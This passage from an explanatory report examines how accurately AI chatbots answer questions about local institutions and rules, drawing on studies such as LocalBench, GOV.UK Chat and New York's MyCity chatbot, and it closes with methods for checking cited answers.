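Each place and language also needs its own sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to find similar points in reviews of scientific papers. The hand-labelled examples all involved AI reviews, but the researchers also applied the correction to pairs of human reviews, which they call a plausible but untested assumption. Measuring a judge on English answers and applying the result to Icelandic ones would rest on a similar assumption, probably a riskier one given how much detectors vary by language.

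### How many claims to judge by hand

Even if people judge every claim perfectly, a small sample can miss a real difference. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n claims is 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n). The table applies this formula to places A and B, assuming the measured rates are exactly 16% and 24%.

| Claims judged in each place | Place A | Place B | Difference | Range for the difference |
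|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% ± 7 | 24% ± 8 | 8 points | −3 to 19 points |
| 400 | 16% ± 4 | 24% ± 4 | 8 points | 2.5 to 13.5 points |

With 100 claims from each place, the range includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. With 400, the range excludes zero. But even a sample of 400 can miss a real difference. If the true rates are 16% and 24%, testing 400 claims from each place will show a clear difference about 80% of the time, and testing 100 from each will show one only about 30% of the time.

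These figures assume that the claims are independent, but claims from the same answer often aren't. If a model confuses two universities, it may get the fee, the deadline and the city wrong together. With eight claims per answer and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, 400 claims give an estimate only about as precise as 235 independent claims would. For the same total number of claims, it is therefore better to judge fewer per answer and include more answers.

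To compute the margin of error, the tester should resample whole answers with replacement and recalculate the rate, repeating this thousands of times. The study of scientific reviews resampled whole papers this way and also drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time, so its margins included uncertainty about both the sample and the judge's accuracy.

The plan for Iceland includes 50 questions about real programmes. If the model got a fifth of them wrong, its error rate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a model that is usually right from one that is often wrong, but not to rank two good models.

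### Checks without a reference answer

Writing reference answers is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to detect likely errors without them. They can ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement between the replies as a warning. SelfCheckGPT compares the wording of the replies, while semantic entropy groups them by meaning, so that "1 March" and "the first of March" count as the same answer. Researchers can also train a small program to recognise errors from the numbers inside the model as it generates a reply. This works only with open models, so someone who uses ChatGPT or Claude can only use the repeated-question method.

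In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on four open models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The questions covered capitals, countries, official languages and academic subjects. The researchers scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than guessing.

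On questions about capitals, which included the seats of small American counties, the accuracy of Llama 70B fell from 86% in English to 37% in Bengali and 31% in Urdu. The score of a detector that used the model's internal signals fell much less, from 80 in English to 69 in Bengali and 71 in Urdu. Since guessing would score 50, the fall to 69 removes more than a third of the detector's advantage over chance, though the researchers conclude that detectors are fairly robust in lower-resource languages. The labels were also less reliable outside English, because the rule for recognising a correct answer matched human judgments more than 95% of the time in English but only a little over 88% in the other languages.

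Detectors that used internal signals did better than those that compared repeated replies, but they needed labelled training examples in the language being tested. When the researchers trained a detector on English alone, its average score on the capitals questions was about 56 in Bengali and 52 in Urdu, close to guessing. Training on all five languages raised these scores to 71 and 67. A tester who wants such a detector for Icelandic would therefore still need reference answers for Icelandic questions.

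*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) found that the loss depends heavily on the model. The study tested six open models on the same 772 questions in English and Arabic. GPT-4o labelled the answers as right or wrong, and agreed with a human expert on 91.1% of a sample of 180 from the wider study. The table gives the scores for Arabic answers on the same scale.

| Model | Detector trained on Arabic | Detector trained on English |
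|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 65 | 51 |
| SILMA 9B | 79 | 43 |
| Phi-4-mini | 78 | 78 |
| Ministral 8B | 79 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71 | 67 |
| Aya 23 8B | 76 | 73 |

The detector for Phi-4-mini worked equally well after training on either language. For SILMA, the detector trained on English was worse than guessing because it tended to rate right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. The two models with the worst results, SILMA and ALLaM, are the ones that specialise in Arabic, so a detector trained on English may not work in another language even if the model is strong in that language.

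Detectors may also do well in development and then do worse on harder questions. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams built detectors for errors in Arabic answers without access to search. The winner for new questions scored 94 on the development data but 77 on the final test, which used only questions chosen because they tend to produce errors. The organisers also tried giving the detectors six possible answers, one of them correct. Compared with using the model's reply alone, this raised the average combined score for detecting errors and choosing the right answer by about 15% on general knowledge and 6% on Islamic knowledge.

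Repeating a question can't expose an error that the model makes every time. If a model has learned California's 21-day limit as the deadline for returning any tenant's deposit, it will give 21 days in all 20 replies about Sydney, so a method that looks for disagreement will find none. This follows from how the method works, and none of these studies measures how often it happens. Internal signals might also miss such errors if they mainly reflect the model's uncertainty.

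A check for disagreement seems most likely to miss outdated facts and transfer errors, because the training text may state the old fee or the other place's rule many times. Disagreement was associated with more errors in *Place Matters*, so a tester with limited time can use it to decide which claims to look up first. The tester should also look up a random sample of the stable claims, because otherwise the error rate will leave out the mistakes that the model repeats most consistently.

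## Whether web search and official sources remove the errors

Web search removes an error about a local institution only if a page with the right fact exists, the search finds it, and the model reads it correctly. In a test about US counties, search raised one model's accuracy by about four percentage points and lowered another's by eleven. Assistants that use only official pages also make mistakes.

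### Where a search-assisted answer goes wrong

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, is a useful example because its makers have published how it works. It answers only from guidance on GOV.UK, the government's main website. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and the tool's official record of October 2025, Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, describe these steps:

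1. Software filters the website, leaving out documents likely to contain personal data and favouring current, authoritative ones. In October 2025 this left about 100,000 of more than 700,000 pages.
2. It splits the pages into about 700,000 passages, following their headings, and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When a user asks something, a model decides whether it is a greeting, a request for advice or a question that the guidance can answer.
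4. The system converts the question into numbers too, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and moves the more current and relevant ones up the ranking.
5. A model generates an answer from these passages and adds links to the pages.
6. A further check looks for unwanted advice, poor quality and the wrong tone before the user sees the answer.

General assistants such as ChatGPT follow a similar process but search the open web, where they may retrieve pages from agents, newspapers or foreign governments instead of the official page. Errors about local institutions can enter at five points.

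| What goes wrong | Example | What a checker sees in the citation |
|---|---|---|
| No page contains the fact | Whether an admissions office accepts late documents | No link, or a page on a related subject that doesn't mention the point |
| The page is a scan, or the search index leaves it out | A fee in a scanned PDF | A link to the homepage, a news report or a directory instead |
| Another page ranks higher | An agent's fee list, or Swedish rules for a question about Iceland | A sentence that matches the claim, but the wrong owner or country |
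| The page is out of date | The University of Akureyri's page with the old ISK 75,000 fee | The right owner and a matching sentence, but an old date or none |
| The model misreads the page | Tuition that starts in 2027, reported as already in force | The right page, but a sentence that differs from the claim or adds a condition |

The third and fourth failures are the easiest to miss, because a checker who only looks for the sentence will find it.

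A language model can misread a page when software splits it into passages. The first version of GOV.UK Chat worked with whole pages, but some were too long for the model, according to Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Splitting pages solves that problem but can separate a figure from the year or condition given further up. The current version therefore sends the model the headings along with each passage.

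*How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026), a blog post from Britain's Department for Business and Trade, gives the hypothetical example of someone searching Google for the cost of setting up a charity. Broome (2026), quoting the post under the same title, reports that Google's AI summary gave the cost as £40 by post or £13 online, but that setting up a company has cost £124 or £100 since 1 February 2026. A checker who opens the cited pages can see whether the low figures came from an old page or the model invented them, since invented figures won't appear on any cited page. The department's correction needs checking too, because the search was about a charity, the fees are for a company, and not every charity is a company.

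### What LocalBench found

*LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026; first released in November 2025) tested models on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. Of the questions, 6,120 came from the census and other statistics, 4,662 from local news articles of 2020 and 2021, and 4,000 from local forums on Reddit. A model drafted the news and Reddit questions, and software filtered them. Typical questions ask for a county's median household income or the name of a city programme.

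The study tested 11 different models but reports 13, because it counts GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro twice, once with search and once without. Newer models have since replaced both. A judge model graded the narrative answers, and its grades matched human grades on 96% of a sample of 200. A numerical answer counted as correct if it was within 2% of the official figure.

| Model | Narrative, no search | Narrative, with search | Numerical, no search | Numerical, with search |
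|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 35.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 56.8% | 12.8% | 12.8% |

The highest scores of any model were 56.8% on narrative questions and 15.5% on numerical ones, both with search.

The paper's summary states that search improved Gemini's accuracy by 13.6% and reduced that of the GPT series by 11.4%. Both figures are percentage points. The GPT figure is correct for GPT-4.1, the only GPT model tested with search, and is a relative fall of 24%. The Gemini figure compares two different models, Gemini 2.5 Pro with search (56.8%) and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it (43.2%). With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 4.3 points. The same mistake affects the numerical questions, where the paper reports a gain of 5.3 points for Gemini although the Pro model scored 12.8% with and without search.

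#### Why GPT-4.1 did worse with search

The answer limit of 256 tokens, or somewhat under 200 words, may be part of the explanation. The reference answers average only about four tokens, but search-assisted answers often include quotations and links, so the limit could have cut some off before they reached the fact. GPT-4.1's answers probably became wordier, since the share that matched the reference word for word fell from 32.2% to 13.5%. But its numerical accuracy more than doubled under the same limit. The paper doesn't report how many answers were cut short, and the researchers didn't test a higher limit, so its effect is unknown.

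Abstentions explain only part of the drop. GPT-4.1 answered every narrative question without search and 92.9% of them with it. Even if it had answered the other 7.1% correctly, its score would have been 42.7%, below the 47.0% it scored without search.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the two models differ in how well they use retrieved text. But the models also used different search tools, so GPT-4.1 may have received worse pages. To separate these causes, a tester would have to give both models the same pages.

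LocalBench is also a hard test for any search engine, because many of its answers come from small newspapers and forum threads, which search engines index poorly. A university's current fee should be easier to find. But the best model with search got about five out of six numerical questions wrong or didn't answer them, even though the figures were in public statistics.

#### Rural and urban counties

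The study has 3,793 questions about rural counties, 4,166 about suburban ones and 6,823 about urban ones. It doesn't report accuracy separately for each group, so it can't show whether search helps less in rural places.

*Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) compared rural and urban areas using more than 12,000 questions. Models did better for urban areas than for rural ones on material from local news, but worse on material from social media. The researchers attribute the worse urban results to slang and more complex conversations. Questions about permits or council decisions are closer to the news material, so rural answers probably need more checking, although the study didn't test such questions separately.

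### Current chatbots on British rules

Tests of 2026 models on local rules are still scarce. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports on ten weeks of asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. The first phase covers 22 questions, including some on voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff annotated the answers by hand.

Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. The errors were mostly of two kinds that also occur in answers about universities and tenancies. Some chatbots gave an old policy or figure as current, and several presented the rules of one UK nation as if they applied in all four. An example of the second kind comes from the Open Data Institute's CitizenQuery test, in which Qwen3 32B wrongly told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant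 is available in Scotland.

In a handful of cases, a chatbot gave clearly inconsistent answers to the same question. A checker should therefore save each answer with its date, and shouldn't assume that a chatbot that answered correctly one day will do so the next. Because the test had only 22 questions, it is better evidence of the kinds of error than of how often they occur. It also measures the answers that users of these chatbots receive, without isolating the contribution of search.

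### Assistants that use only official pages

If an assistant can retrieve only the country's own official pages, its search will not return agents' or foreign governments' sites. It can still make errors if a page is out of date, the guidance has gaps, or it misreads the text.

#### GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the assistant's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in March 2026. By then, its makers had run two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in an app. The government opened the assistant to all users of the app in May 2026.

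Subject experts and automated tools judge the answers, and rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many "inaccurate" answers covered only part of the question, so the remaining 10% is not a rate of false claims. But the judges check facts against GOV.UK, so an answer that repeats an outdated GOV.UK page could pass as accurate.

The assistant answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of all in-scope questions received an accurate answer. Its makers also say it scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but they publish no figures for those assistants.

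The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that publishes tax guidance, tested the assistant in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a good answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But when asked about giving a house to a sister, the assistant said that no capital gains tax would be due. Tax may be due, because the tax authority generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value.

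A third answer was partly right. A user with a £33,000 pension asked whether to repay a winter heating payment. The assistant began with a confident "no", but the £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income, and the user might have had other income. The answer later advised checking the threshold, but a hurried reader could have stopped at the first line.

| | Government Digital Service | LITRG |
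|---|---|---|
| Questions | Asked by pilot users, on all topics | Common tax questions chosen by LITRG |
| Number | 1,338 in-scope questions reviewed in the app pilot | Not given |
| Judges | Subject experts and automated tools | LITRG |
| Result | 90% accurate | Lower accuracy, no percentage |

Both results can be right, because an assistant can be 90% accurate overall and worse on tax, where the answer often depends on circumstances that the user hasn't mentioned. LITRG points out that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. If it had asked 20 questions and found 16 answers right, for example, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. A separate official figure for tax would be more useful than the overall 90%, especially since Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that tax is among the subjects people ask about most.

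#### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. It used Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of its business web pages. In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY found that it told businesses they could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and told landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) confirms that all three are illegal, except that landlords can turn away tenants with vouchers in rare circumstances.

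Quartz reported that the city's website included the rule against discriminating by source of income, and Entrepreneur reported that it included the rule requiring shops to accept cash. The errors therefore didn't come from a lack of official information. Either the system didn't retrieve these pages or the model misread them, and the reporting doesn't establish which. The reporters chose questions that mattered to businesses and tenants, so their findings can't be used to calculate an error rate.

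The city kept the chatbot online and corrected some answers. When Entrepreneur tested it in April 2024, it still gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour, the previous year's figure, instead of $16. The city also added a warning not to use the answers as professional advice, but when The Markup asked, the chatbot answered that it could be used for professional business advice.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

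#### When the owner changes what an assistant will answer

The US government launched a chatbot on its America.gov site on 29 September 2026. At first, its answers contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including that he won the 2020 election. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that within days the chatbot stopped answering certain political questions, although it still contradicted Trump on other points. The change led to speculation about political interference. The owner of an official assistant can therefore affect which questions it answers, so a checker should not treat a refusal as evidence about the facts.

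### Will better models make these errors rare?

Officials in New York argued that errors were a normal part of a new technology. Ingrid Lewis-Martin, the previous mayor's chief adviser, compared the city's MyCity chatbot to MapQuest, an early online map service that made mistakes before it improved. MyCity did not improve in this way, but other systems provide better evidence for the argument. GOV.UK Chat became more accurate partly because the underlying models improved, and the newest models tested on Thai law almost never invented a section. Models that run several searches and compare the dates on pages should also make fewer errors caused by badly ranked or outdated sources.

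Web search and official sources don't remove all the errors, mainly because some local facts are not published and official sources disagree about others. No search will find an admissions office's unwritten practice. A model can resolve conflicts like the one between the University of Akureyri's two fee pages only if it can identify which body decides the matter. Even when given the correct sections of Thai law, leading models got some verdicts wrong.

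People also disagree about how GOV.UK Chat compares with human advisers. Ian Murray, then the UK's minister for digital government, called it "much more accurate than the human context". Bearing & Course Advisory, a consultancy, objects that a person can ask for details, recognise an exception or refer the case to an expert. GOV.UK Chat can now ask clarifying questions, but it has no access to a user's personal records and can't yet pass the conversation to a department's staff.

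The optimistic view is more convincing for facts that appear clearly on one current official page. For unpublished facts, the number of errors will depend on whether models abstain. The Government Digital Service wants its assistant to give a partial answer or none where guidance is limited, which avoids factual errors. Search raised the abstention rate of the two models in LocalBench from zero to 7% or 8% of the narrative questions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave wrong answers to about 35% of the questions and GPT-4.1 to about 57%.

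A better test would sort local questions into those with one clear official page, those with conflicting pages and those with none. Testers could then ask successive models the questions with and without search. If the optimists are right, errors should fall quickly in the first group. The other two groups would show whether models have learned to report conflicting or missing pages.

### What publishers of official information can do

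The most direct step is to remove old pages. GOV.UK had 700,000 published pages in February 2024 and has gained many since, according to the business department's post quoted in *Why AI is picking up incorrect government information* (2026). People rarely came across the outdated ones, but AI systems now find and use them. The department has been reviewing its pages to confirm who is responsible for each and decide whether to update or retire it. In an earlier post from the department, *How AI-ready content can boost policy effectiveness*, Leary (2025) argues that publishers should concentrate on the quality of their own content because they control it directly.

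The web agency Numiko advises public bodies to let AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) read their sites, to date pages clearly and to use structured data, which are labels in a page's code that identify a figure as, say, a fee. The ways in which search fails suggest some further steps:

- Keep each fee or deadline on one page and redirect old addresses to it.
- Put the year, the place and the people affected in the same sentence as the figure, so that a passage is still clear when software separates it from the page.
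- Use ordinary text for figures, not scans.
- State what doesn't exist. A sentence such as "We have no bachelor's programmes taught in English" gives a search something to find.
- Describe common exceptions, or state that staff decide case by case.

The evidence that such changes help is indirect. GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% to 90% as its makers improved how they filter, split and rank pages. But the models also improved over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the work on the pages. Numiko's recommendations are professional advice rather than test results.

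A publisher could run a small experiment to test whether correcting its pages makes chatbot answers more accurate. A university might choose 40 facts, correct the pages for a random half, and leave the rest until later. Staff would ask several chatbots about all 40 facts each week, before and after the corrections. If accuracy rose more for the corrected half, the corrections were probably the reason, because a new model or search engine would affect both halves. The university should correct pages with serious errors at once and leave them out of the experiment.

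### How to check a cited answer

A link under an answer may support only one of its claims, so a checker should go through these steps for each claim:

1. **Open the page.** Save a copy with the date. If the link is dead or the page is about something else, the citation has failed, but the claim may still be true.
2. **Identify the owner.** Find out who runs the site and whether that body decides the matter. If it doesn't, use the page only as a lead to the official record.
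3. **Find the date.** Look for the year to which the rule or figure applies. A recent "last updated" date isn't enough, because an editor may have changed only another part of the page.
4. **Find the sentence.** Search for the figure or a key term, then read the text around it for conditions and exceptions.
5. **Confirm the place.** Check the country, the state or region, and the institution. A page on a national website may apply to only part of the country.

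Suppose a model answers that registration at the University of Akureyri costs ISK 75,000 for 2026–27 and cites the university's page *Information regarding applications*. The link works, the page belongs to the university, and it gives that figure for the right institution. But the figure is old, and the checker may discover this only by opening the council's fee regulations, which give ISK 100,000 for that year. The checker should record that the cited page supports the claim, that the claim is false, and that the source is out of date.
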